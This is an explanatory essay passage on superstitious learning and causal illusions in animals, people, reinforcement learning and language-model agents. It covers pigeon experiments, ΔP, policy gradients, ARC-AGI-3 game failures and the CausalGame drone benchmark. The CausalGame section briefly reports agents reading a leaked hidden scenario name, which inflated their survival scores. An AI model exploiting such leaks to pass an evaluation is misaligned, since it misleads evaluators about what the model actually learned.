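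Another problem is that many studies ask people what they think instead of measuring what they do. In one study covered by the review, Aeschleman and colleagues told some participants to keep the word "good" on a computer screen and others to stop the word "bad" from appearing. Nothing the participants did affected the screen. The people most confident that they had found a method were those trying to prevent "bad" when it appeared only every six minutes, or never, because almost anything they tried seemed to work.

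### Behaviour without the belief

A bird that turns in circles before food arrives has a false causal model only if it expects no food to come when it stands still. The turning is a superstition in the behavioural sense whether or not the bird expects this, so the ritual alone can't show what the bird believes.

Some evidence suggests that pigeons perform useless actions without believing that those actions bring food. Staddon and Simmelhag describe a 1969 experiment by Williams and Williams in which a light came on a few seconds before food. Pigeons pecked at the light even when each peck turned it off and cancelled the food. A belief that pecking brought food is unlikely to explain why they kept pecking.

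Peter Killeen tested whether pigeons could tell if they had caused an event. A lit key went dark, sometimes because the bird had pecked it and sometimes because the computer had turned it off. The bird then pecked one side key to report that it had caused this and the other to report that it had not. The birds were right on 80–90% of trials. When one answer was rewarded more, they became more likely to give it, so a pigeon that could usually tell the difference might still act as if it had caused more than it did.

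Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), repeated the test with six pigeons and two more kinds of event, a brief food delivery and a brief blackout. The birds were not generally biased towards reporting that they had caused the event unless they already preferred the key on that side. The researchers conclude that an animal's behaviour can fail to match the true cause because of a bias, rather than a failure to detect that cause. But their birds were least accurate after food, even with extra training, possibly because eating disrupted their memory of what came before it. Skinner also used food, so his birds may have been less sure of what they had caused than Killeen's were.

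In people, too, superstitious behaviour can be a poor guide to superstitious belief. *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* describes a reward task that measured both. People inclined to magical thinking performed about as many useless actions as other people, but they tested fewer hypotheses and believed more strongly in causal links they had never tested. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (2026) goes further and treats superstitions as primarily beliefs, which need not show in behaviour at any given moment.

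### Contingency

To find out whether an action really matters, a learner has to compare what happens with it and without it. Psychologists call the difference contingency and write it as

ΔP = P(effect with cause) − P(effect without cause)

If 80% of patients who take a pill recover and 50% of those who don't take it recover, ΔP is 0.3. If 80% recover either way, ΔP is zero, even though most patients who take the pill recover.

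Suppose one patient takes the pill and recovers. The recovery rate with the pill is 1/1, or 1. The rate without it is 0/0, which is undefined, because nobody has gone without the pill. ΔP could be anything from 0, if every untreated patient would recover too, to 1, if none would. A learner that starts by treating every recovery rate as equally likely would now expect a rate of 2/3 with the pill and still 1/2 without it, so its expected ΔP would be only about 0.17. To be confident that the pill works, the learner needs to know from elsewhere how often people recover without it.

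More cases won't help much if they are all of the same kind. After 100 treated patients, the learner has a good estimate of how treated patients fare but still has no data on untreated ones. A pigeon that turns in every interval likewise never finds out that the food would come without the turn.

Even when a learner sees cases both with and without the action, it may give too much weight to the coincidences between action and outcome. Suppose 80 of 100 patients take a pill and 64 of them recover, while 16 of the other 20 recover without it. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, so ΔP is zero. But the learner has seen 64 patients take the pill and get better, and only 16 get better without it. People in this situation often develop a causal illusion, a belief in a causal link that the evidence doesn't support. *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*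 (2015) found that believers developed more causal illusions in the laboratory than nonbelievers.

An uneven choice of cases can't be the whole explanation. *Causal illusion in the core of pseudoscientific beliefs* (2022) describes an experiment in which a light bulb came on about 60% of the time whether or not the participant pressed a switch. The researchers told participants to press on about half the trials, so everyone saw what happened with and without a press. Participants who were more superstitious still tended to have a stronger illusion that the switch worked.

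A high ΔP doesn't prove causation either. ΔP was about 0.53 for Cheryl's bananas and her migraines, even though the bananas were harmless, and it fell to zero once a coin toss determined when she ate one.

### Causal illusions in language models

A language model can receive all the cases in one list, so it should have an advantage over a person who has to remember them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested three models from 2024 this way. They generated 1,000 sets of 20 to 100 patients in which ΔP was zero. Each set listed whether each patient was treated and whether the patient recovered. The model played a doctor or medical researcher and rated the treatment's effectiveness on a scale from 0 (no effect) through 50 (quite effective) to 100 (totally effective).

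| Model | Average rating | Standard deviation | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.74 | 11.41 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.54 | 19.67 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.07 | 23.72 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues count any rating above 0 as a sign of the illusion, which is too strict. If four of ten treated patients and four of ten untreated patients recover, the treatment might still change the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in either direction, so a cautious doctor might rate it slightly above 0. Some of the sets also involved drugs that are known to work, such as paracetamol for fever, where a good reasoner would trust decades of medicine over 20 patients. But these problems explain little of the result. Small samples can't reasonably justify an average rating of 76, and the models rated invented medicines, if anything, slightly higher than familiar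 ones.

The rating scale may explain part of the result. Carro and colleagues note that models may avoid extreme answers, and here the right answer was at the end of the scale. They tested no treatments that worked, so a model that always answered about 50 to avoid extremes would seem as prone to the illusion as one that misread the data. They also did not test people on the same task or ask the models to reason step by step, which current models commonly do before answering. Newer models may be less prone to the illusion, since most of those in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* lacked the usual human biases.

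The test also differs greatly from learning from one example. The models had at least 20 cases, including untreated patients, so they had the information needed for both terms of ΔP but used it incorrectly. A learner with one event lacks that information, however skilled it is at weighing evidence.

In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) tested four models current in January 2026, including GPT 5.2, with and without a written rule. The models chose between two opponents at rock–paper–scissors. One opponent gave them a 70% chance of winning for the first 40 rounds, and the other did for the next 40. ChatGPT showed the insensitivity named in the title, which is well documented in people, who often keep following a rule they have been given after the facts behind it have changed. The student in the booth follows the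 rule "long pulls work" in a similar way, but made up that rule rather than being given it.

### One bad meal

Animals learn some causes quite reliably from a single event. If a rat eats something with an unfamiliar taste and becomes ill, it will often avoid that taste afterwards, even if the illness came more than an hour later.

John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed in 1966 that this learning is selective. Their rats drank sweet or salty water from a spout that flashed a light and clicked whenever they licked it. The researchers then made some of the rats ill, with X-rays or a toxin, and gave others electric shocks to the feet. After several such sessions, they tested the taste separately from the light and clicks. Although both groups had met the same cues, the rats that had been ill avoided only the taste, and the rats that had been shocked avoided only the light and clicks.

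Skinner's theory treated closeness in time as enough for learning an association, so it would not predict this difference. A strong prior would predict it, because food often causes illness and flashing lights don't, and the rats behaved as if they knew this. The psychologist Martin Seligman called such learning "prepared", meaning that evolution has made some associations easy to learn and others hard. In Bayesian terms, evolution has already supplied much of the evidence through the rat's prior, so the rat needs very little of its own.

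Seligman once ate steak with béarnaise sauce and became violently ill several hours later. He concluded afterwards that stomach flu was the cause, because a colleague had it too and his wife, who had eaten the same meal, stayed well. He still couldn't stand the sauce, but he didn't come to dislike the plates, his wife's company or the opera they had seen that evening, which had also come before the illness.

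He was right about the cause, but his appetite changed as if he had believed the wrong one. So a person can correct a false causal model and still keep the behaviour it would have produced. This is the reverse of the superstitious believer who never acts on the belief, and it means that explaining the mistake behind a bad habit may not remove the habit.

### When superstition is the price of a good policy

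Avoiding a safe sauce does far less harm than eating poison twice. Biologists have used this kind of trade-off to explain why natural selection has not eliminated superstition.

Jan Beck and Wolfgang Forstmeier argued in 2007 that any animal that learns from coincidences needs some threshold of evidence for treating one as causal, much as a statistical test needs a significance level. A lower threshold produces more superstitions but misses fewer real causes. Suppose an animal meets 100 coincidences, five of which reflect a real cause, and it loses 50 units of food for each real cause it misses and 1 unit for each false one it accepts. A strict learner that accepts two real causes and one false one loses 151 units. A lenient learner that accepts all five real causes and 30 false ones loses only 30 units, even though most of the causes it accepts are false.

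Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko put the argument as an inequality in 2009. An animal hears a rustle in the grass, and a predator follows with probability p. If hiding costs c and hiding from a real predator saves b, natural selection favours hiding whenever

p × b > c

If being caught is 100 times as harmful as hiding, the animal should hide whenever p is above 1%. At p = 2%, it will hide needlessly 98 times in 100 and still be following the best policy. *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* makes the same point about mistaking a branch for a snake, and adds that the advantage of such caution may shrink or reverse in settings where false alarms do more harm.

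Foster and Kokko also considered animals that can't tell two situations apart. Suppose a predator follows 3% of rustles in the grass and no rustles in the treetops, and the two kinds are equally common. If the animal can't distinguish them, the average risk is 1.5%, so it should hide from both. It will then react for its whole life to rustles in the treetops, which are never followed by a predator.

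The same rule made even a doubtful button worth pressing at the office door. The animal that hides at p = 2% may judge the danger accurately. So the model explains why useless behaviour can be common among well-adapted animals, but it doesn't show that evolution favours false beliefs. Beck and Forstmeier come closer to explaining beliefs. They suggest that people gained so much from looking for mechanisms behind patterns that they also came to believe in mechanisms that don't exist.

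Neither argument supports a lenient threshold for a learner whose false alarms do serious harm, or for one that could easily check before acting.

### Accidental credit in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by rewarding it, and it can credit useless actions in much the way Skinner described. In policy-gradient methods, the system has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. After a run, the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

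α × R × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where α is the size of the step, R is the reward for the run, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken at step t. The sum covers every action in the run. A positive reward therefore makes all of them more likely, whether or not they helped.

Suppose a robot is learning to open a door controlled by a button. On each run it decides independently whether to press the button and whether to tap the wall, each with a probability of 50%. For an action with probability p, the standard update raises the parameter that sets p by αR(1 − p) if the robot took the action and lowers it by αRp if it didn't, where R is the reward and α is the learning rate. On the first run the robot does both and the door opens, for a reward of 1. With α = 1, each parameter goes up by 0.5, so the probability of tapping rises from 50% to 62%, the same as the probability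 of pressing, even though only the button opens the door.

Averaging over many runs separates pressing from tapping. The door opens only when the robot presses, so pressing gets +0.5 in half the runs and nothing in the rest, for an average of +0.25. Tapping gets +0.5 in successful runs that include a tap and −0.5 in successful runs that don't, which cancel out on average. In a single run, luck can move the tapping parameter as far as the pressing parameter. Over 100 runs, the average for tapping is typically off by about 0.035, and over 10,000 by about 0.0035.

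In Skinner's account, a habit that becomes more common coincides with reward more often and so grows stronger. The policy gradient doesn't produce this loop on average, because a more common action gets less credit each time. If the robot taps on 90% of runs, a successful run with a tap adds 0.1 to the tap's credit and a successful run without one subtracts 0.9, so the average change is still zero. But this also means that nothing weakens a useless habit once luck has established it, unless the habit takes extra time or the designer adds a penalty for it.

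Most current methods also subtract a baseline, such as the average reward from several attempts at the same problem, so that only better-than-usual attempts make their actions more likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, nothing changes, so a learner of this kind would have learned nothing from food that arrived at fixed intervals.

Averaging fails when a useless action regularly accompanies a useful one. If the robot always taps before it presses, tapping gets exactly as much credit as pressing, however many runs it makes. Something similar happened in Catania and Cutts (1963), *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*. Pressing one button occasionally produced a reward and pressing another never did, but people kept pressing both. A press on the useless button could come shortly before a rewarded press on the other. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, the useless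 presses stopped when the researchers imposed a delay after each switch between buttons, which kept those presses from coming just before a reward.

The credit problem is larger for language models, because one answer can contain thousands of words and receive a single reward at the end. If only one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, everything in that attempt gets credit, including the wrong turns the model recovered from. In an October 2025 interview, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw".

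The closest parallel to Skinner's experiment in a language model is probably *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Rulin Shao and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether the answer was right. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Before this training, the model already wrote computer code as part of its reasoning in 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code. Spurious rewards raised that share to more than 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this useful habit, often gained nothing.

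Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards largely to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of a word. This limit favours what the model already tends to do. Because this bias is consistent, averaging over more runs doesn't remove it. Critics have since argued that the model had probably seen some of the test problems before, which would make the rise in its score less impressive but wouldn't explain the change in its habits. The model's code-writing was associated with right answers, so it wasn't a useless ritual like hopping, but the reward had not selected it for that reason. As with the pigeons, a reward that ignored the learner's behaviour made the learner do more of what it was already inclined to do.

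Training lets an algorithm average over many runs, but an agent that writes itself a lesson after one lucky run has only that run to learn from. The lesson may therefore include steps that didn't contribute to its success.

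## Reaching the goal with a wrong explanation

A false explanation can be harmless to a learner as long as it leads to the same actions as the true one, whereas a useless step usually wastes some effort. If both explanations predict success, the learner can't use a success to tell which is true, just as no one could use the frames of the falling apple to choose between theories that predicted the same frames.

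The learner may still become much more confident in the false explanation, because the success counts against explanations that made it unlikely. Suppose the learner gives a false explanation, A, a prior of 30% and the true explanation, B, a prior of 10%, and both predict success. The other 60% goes to explanations under which success had only a 5% chance. After the success, A has a probability of 70% and B has 23%. A is three times as probable as B, as before, but a learner that considers only A sees its prediction come true and its confidence more than double.

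### A level won on a wrong theory

Games with hidden rules are useful for studying this problem because researchers can compare what a player believes with how the game works. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a set of 135 such games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player gets a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules and no stated goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

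ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examines 160 replays from two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The analysts wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. They then looked for patterns across games and checked the findings by hand. They don't report how often each kind of failure occurred. GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the scored runs, so they used separate runs in which it was encouraged to describe its thinking.

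The most common failure was to learn what an action did without learning what it was for. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it could use the two together to copy the target picture. Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about matching a key to a goal, as if it were Breakout.

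Sometimes a model won a level without understanding the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported its character. The player can switch to a second character, so the model had probably mistaken switching for teleporting. The first level was easy enough to complete anyway. The second required the player to match shapes and push things, but the early win had led Opus 4.7 to base its strategy on its guess about clicking. It now believed that it should "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered.

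A model can also form a false explanation after succeeding with a correct one. In ar25, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a correct account of mirrored movement and discovered the second level's new mechanic, but then began to infer false rules about punching holes.

ARC Prize reports that Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a false theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to commit to any. In ka59, GPT-5.5 identified the two targets and the second character but never built a plan on them. In ar25, it named the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. It had considered the correct explanation, but the evidence didn't lead it to settle on one. Advice to doubt its theories might have helped Opus 4.7 in ka59, but it wouldn't suit GPT-5.5, which was already too reluctant to commit to one.

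### The tile that looked collected

*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) traces a similar mistake move by move. It studies a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source model, which played by writing short Python programs. In ls20, the player must reach a goal that opens only when a figure called the key matches it in shape, colour and orientation. Stepping on a white plus rotates the key.

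In one play, the model stepped on the plus, the key turned to match the goal, and the game flashed a signal. The model noticed the flash but thought it had collected the plus, as players collect objects in many video games. It then took a seven-move route to the goal. Both its theory and the true explanation predicted that the goal would open, so reaching the goal couldn't reveal the mistake. Stepping on the plus again would have revealed it, because the key would have turned a second time. The model corrected itself eight replies later, writing that "the plus was NEVER collected".

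A human player who reached the same point stepped back onto the plus two moves later. This undid the match and delayed the win, but it let the player see again what the plus did. Aioanei and colleagues call this "momentum" in inquiry, meaning that a player keeps investigating something unexplained even when the way to the goal is open. In 17 of 18 recorded human games, the player paused longer than usual after first turning the key, and in nine the player turned it again before entering the goal. The model turned it again in one of four plays.

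This comparison is weaker than it looks. Eleven of the human recordings, including seven of the nine returns, come from an older version of the game that starts the player in a different place. In the version the model played, people went back in two games out of seven, which is hardly different from one in four. Players may also step back for fun or by accident, and Aioanei and colleagues note that the recordings don't establish a motive.

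The third level, which introduces a tile that changes the key's colour, provides better evidence of a difference. In another set of four plays, the model named the new tile at the start of the level every time, once calling it a "color wheel". But in three of them it first walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. It had identified the tile and described it sensibly, but hadn't worked out what it implied for the next move. In all seven human recordings from the current version, the player went to the colour tile before the turning tile.

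A success can support only the parts of an explanation that the successful plan relied on. In a play of cd82, the model had written a table of what happens when paint is poured from each direction. After completing the third level, it wrote that the table's entries "were validated by level 3's completion", but its winning plan had not included a pour from the left, so the success was no evidence for that entry.

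Aioanei and colleagues also examined 109 plays that had stopped partway, mostly on levels that the model had completed in other plays. AI agents read each play alongside the game's source code and named a wrong theory of the level as the main problem in 38 plays, more than any other cause. In a subset of 50 plays, the model always stated a rule, but the agents judged that only 11 plays included a proper test of the rule before the model relied on it. That count is unreliable, because agents who reread 32 of the plays without seeing the earlier judgments found a proper test in 21 of them, compared with eight in the first reading. The two readings agreed better on whether the model had carried on despite contrary evidence, and both found that it had in about 20 of the 32.

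### Facts, advice and second attempts

Aioanei and colleagues compared two ways to help a model that had misread something already present in its own output. They sampled replies with no help, with five sentences of advice about checking its work, and with a note stating the fact it had missed. The table shows how often the model's next step matched the step taken in a successful play. Each percentage comes from 16 to 48 replies.

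| What the model had missed | No help | Advice to check | Missed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR25: a control changes which object moves | 88% | 75% | 100% |
| R11L: a click places the piece | 47% | 19% | 94% |
| FT09, level 2: one cell copied wrongly | 6% | 0% | 50% |
| FT09, level 1: a pattern misread as a match | 15% | 6% | 69% |
| TU93: one move | 9% | 13% | 25% |

The fact improved the next step in every case, while the advice did not help overall. But to write such a note, a person or program has to know which fact the model is missing, and the note has to address the model's actual mistake. In another test, two computed descriptions of an action that ended a level changed none of 32 replies. A person then wrote a correction that directly addressed the model's claim, and it changed 10 of 16 replies.

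Improving the next step didn't improve results over whole games. Aioanei and colleagues combined such notes with other aids and ran 975 plays with the package and 975 without it. The average score was 19.19 with the package and 18.84 without it, well within the margin of error. Adding a computed summary of the game to every turn seems to have hurt performance. In sets of ten games, the model completed 41 to 43 levels with the summaries and 45 without them, possibly because the summaries took up space that the model needed for its own history.

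The most useful experiment measured how often the model would recover without help. The researchers picked four points in failed plays, restored the game and the model's conversation at each one, and let the model continue ten times from each. Because the model's replies vary at random, it didn't always repeat its mistake. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations. A useless fix tried once at one of these points would therefore have looked successful about half the time.

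Opus 4.7 never recovered in the ka59 replay, but it might have done so in another run from the same position. One failed run shows that the model can become stuck on a false theory, but not how firmly it holds that theory.

The researchers used this method to test a more specific kind of help. In a game called VC33, one of the model's clicks turned a bar orange and the next turned it grey again, but neither picture the model received showed the orange. At one point in the game, a note explaining this raised completions from 9 in 20 to 17 in 20. Similar notes made no difference at points in three other games, where the model completed the level in 14 of 30 continuations both with and without them, although it mentioned the note nearly every time it received one.

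Finally, they tried to train the model to check its rules. They had it rewrite its replies to include checks, trained it on 736 of the rewritten replies, and ran the original and trained models on 30 games held out of training. The trained model checked 82% of its stated rules against the record, up from 18% for the original, but it completed 55 levels, down from 141.

The researchers don't conclude that checking caused the decline. The trained model's typical reply was also more than three times as long, and each game had the same time limit. Every training example contained a check, so the model had no opportunity to learn when to skip one. A check is worth making if its result could change what the player does next. When the model recalculated something that all of its theories agreed on, it used time without narrowing down which one was true.

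### From under 1% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly after that spring. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score on the official test games was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, the latter by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it has and what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

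GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, as TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The other recent scores in the table come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
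| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score given |

Memory matters a great deal. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning effort, compared with 35.2% under the standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the harness. But the harness contains no information about the games, and it doesn't work equally well for every model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of preserving reasoning and condensing history for GPT-5.6 Sol. With these changes, the model solved all six levels of cd82, in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. Tripling its score from 7.78% still left it far below 99.9%.

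The harness also limits what anyone can conclude from *Guessing Without Momentum*. The best version of that team's system scored 34.38 in the ARC-AGI-3 competition. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56 for a system built on the same Qwen model. Frieder's system keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, so it doesn't have to rediscover them when its history overflows. Frieder attributes the score to many choices working together, including further training, so the files may explain only part of the improvement. Still, many of the failures Aioanei and colleagues recorded were evidently avoidable with the same underlying model.

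Checking can also help if the software around the model does it efficiently. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against everything observed so far. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this system scored about 99% on the public games.

These gains are good evidence that the strongest models now find rules that work. The competition weights each level by its number, so the first level of a six-level game carries only 1/21 of the weight, and a model that wins it by luck and then gets stuck scores very little. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, so it wasn't getting through by trying everything. In one test where it could run code, it wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. A model with a perfect score may still have false rules in its notes,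 but they did little or no harm to its performance.

The games make false theories unusually easy to discover. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If a player has read the board correctly, one failed prediction refutes a rule. The designers also made sure that every game has a solution, and later levels often require a mechanic that a player could misunderstand earlier without consequence. Outside such games, a false theory might work for years before conditions change. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are closed-ended and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, felt vindicated that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust that ability is, and that nobody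 yet knows.

### Survival without understanding

In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a setting where chance and hidden causes make success much harder to interpret. The agent designs a drone by deciding how strongly to protect each of seven parts. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and it sees the damage only on those that return. It then submits a final design and a short report explaining its choice, and the researchers test the design on 1,000 drones.

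In one group of scenarios, bad weather can destroy a drone's antenna, but a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. Suppose storms break half of all antennas, and 90% of drones with a broken antenna survive, compared with 50% of the others. Out of 100 drones, 45 return with a broken antenna and 25 with a working one. An agent looking at the returning drones will see that most have broken antennas and may decide to strengthen them. If only 10% of antennas then break, survival drops from 70% to 54%. More than half of the drones still return, so the agent may think its design is reasonable.

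Across 14 scenarios and 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate, at 68.0%. The best possible designs would have reached 78–85%, and choosing the protection at random gave 52%. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the report. In scenarios where a hidden source of interference affected both the drones' altitude and their survival, just two runs reached a near-optimal survival rate, and both scored zero for causal reasoning.

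Survival and understanding were still partly related. In the antenna scenarios, the average mark on one of the causal-reasoning criteria rose from 0.05 in the worst runs to 0.42 in the best. Language models marked the agents' short reports and agreed only moderately about causal reasoning, so some agents may have understood more than their marks indicate. Understanding also seems to have helped. Among runs in which 75–85% of the trial drones survived, agents that showed causal understanding did 3 points better in the final test than in the trials, while the others did 4.5 points worse. The drop would be expected if those agents had picked a design that did well by luck in a small batch.

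Chance also makes it hard to recognise a good design. If the agent divides its drones into ten batches of 20, the survival rate of a design that truly saves 70% will typically vary by about 10 points from batch to batch, so a single batch can't reliably show a 5-point improvement. In about 10% of the antenna sessions, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a much stronger one. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in one session after 70% of its drones had survived with the weak antenna. An agent that understood why the weak antenna helped would have had a reason to keep it.

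More computation didn't help. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its ordinary reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest. Removing the bias in which drones the agent saw raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5%. Chen and colleagues also found that a software leak had let some agents read the name of the hidden scenario. This raised survival by an average of 18.5 points in the affected trials, so an agent could do well without learning much from its experiments. The researchers closed the leak before collecting their main results. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which GPT-6 Astra has since far surpassed on ARC-AGI-3. Newer models may do better here too, but scores in ARC-AGI-3's deterministic games don't establish that.

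### A penalty after success

An agent that learns only from success gets no signal to correct a false theory that happens to work. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Chang (2026) describes how such a theory can become entrenched. The agent succeeds, the reward strengthens the reasoning that preceded the success, and the agent relies on that reasoning more heavily until conditions change. Skinner proposed a similar loop for his pigeons, in which the reward strengthened a movement instead of a line of reasoning.

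Chang's remedy, epistemic regret minimisation, penalises an agent for wrong causal predictions even when it completes its task. The quantity to minimise is

L = L_task + λR + μL_con

L_task measures failure at the task. R, the epistemic regret, measures how far the agent's predictions about the effects of its actions are from what it observes. L_con measures inconsistency in the agent's causal model. The weights λ and μ set how much R and L_con matter compared with L_task.

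In Chang's example, packages fall from red shelves 70% of the time, but only because the red shelves stand beside a busy loading dock. An agent that blames the colour predicts that packages will also fall 70% of the time from a red shelf far from the dock. The true figure is 10%. Chang measures the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which here is

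R = 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.9) ≈ 1.03

The agent pays this penalty even if it has delivered every package safely. With correct predictions, R would be zero.

Unlike training a model to check its rules more often, this approach penalizes false predictions, so a check that teaches the agent nothing earns it no credit. The objective also still includes the task, which should discourage the agent from using all its time on checks. But a poor choice of λ could bring back either problem.

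Chang tested the idea only through written feedback, without training any model on the penalty. Six language models judged 1,360 short stories in which a causal claim seemed plausible but was false. GPT-5.2 wrongly accepted the claim in 3.7% of them. It corrected 24.5% of these errors when asked "Are you sure?" and 77.6% when told which kind of mistake it had made, such as overlooking selection bias. GPT-4 Turbo's correction rate rose even more, from 31.4% to 90.5%. As in the experiment with missed facts, specific information worked much better than a general prompt to reconsider. In both cases, though, the help relied on prior knowledge of what was wrong.

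An agent working alone would have to get that information from its own actions. Chang offers a proof that an agent can't settle on a false causal model under this objective, because the penalty will stay above zero. In effect, the proof assumes that the agent takes some action whose result its model predicts incorrectly. In ls20, the agent predicted that the goal would open, and it did, so the penalty for that move would have been zero. The penalty would have risen only if the agent had stepped on the plus again, predicting that nothing would happen, and the key had turned.

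## Choosing tests that could prove the explanation wrong

A test distinguishes between explanations when they predict different results. Stepping on the plus a second time would have been such a test, but walking to the goal was not.

### How much a test can tell

Some tests discriminate better than others, and information theory gives a way to compare them. It measures a learner's uncertainty in bits, as

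H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

where p(h) is the probability of explanation h and the sum runs over every explanation on the list. The expected information gain of a test is the uncertainty before it, minus the average uncertainty after it:

IG = H(before) − Σ P(r) × H(after result r)

The gain is zero if every explanation predicts the same thing, and a yes/no test can never gain more than one bit.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 switches controls a lamp and that each is equally likely to be the one. Someone turns them all on and the lamp lights. The learner's uncertainty is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, so it needs at least ten yes/no tests to be sure of finding the switch. Ten are enough if it can set the switches in groups. It first turns on only 500, which leaves 500 candidates whether or not the lamp lights. The next nine tests leave at most 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

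A learner that turns on one switch at a time gains only about 0.011 bits from its first test and will need about 500 tests on average. A learner that turns on all 1,000 again gains nothing, because the lamp will light whichever switch controls it. If the lamp responds incorrectly one time in ten, even the best test provides only 0.53 bits, and the learner will typically need 19 or more tests to be nearly certain.

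Repeating a successful action is usually a poor test for the same reason. If the robot at the office door rolled onto a pressure mat to reach the button, doing both again will open the door whichever one controls it. Pressing the button with a long stick from beside the mat would show which one does. Repetition does help to rule out luck, such as a loose wire. It would also expose the ten-minute timer, because the robot would unknowingly be changing the time of the press, and the door would probably stay shut.

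*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) traces this way of choosing experiments to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. In the 2026 paper, a language model writes the rival explanations as explicit probabilistic models. The calculation of expected gain covers only the explanations on the learner's list. If the true explanation isn't on the list, a test with no expected gain may still produce a result that none of the listed explanations predicted, so such a test is sometimes worth trying.

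### Two, four, six

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule once they felt highly confident. The rule was simply that the numbers increase.

Six students gave the correct rule at their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule, usually a narrower one such as "increasing in twos", and one never announced a rule. A typical student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, was told each time that her numbers fitted, and announced that each number is two more than the last. All four triples fitted both her rule and the true one, so her tests could not show which was correct.

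The six who succeeded were more likely to test triples that conflicted with the reasons they had given for earlier choices. In Wason's count, the ratio of conflicting to agreeing triples averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22. The six also tried more triples before announcing a rule, 8.0 on average compared with 3.7.

Only a triple that breaks a student's narrow rule and still gets a "yes" can refute that rule, as 1-17-23 did for one of the six. A "no" to 6-4-2 doesn't refute "increasing in twos", because that rule also predicts a "no".

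Some students held on to a rule even after Wason told them it was wrong. Just over half of the triples they tried next still fit it, and three students announced the same rule again in different words. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on how somebody pronounced it.

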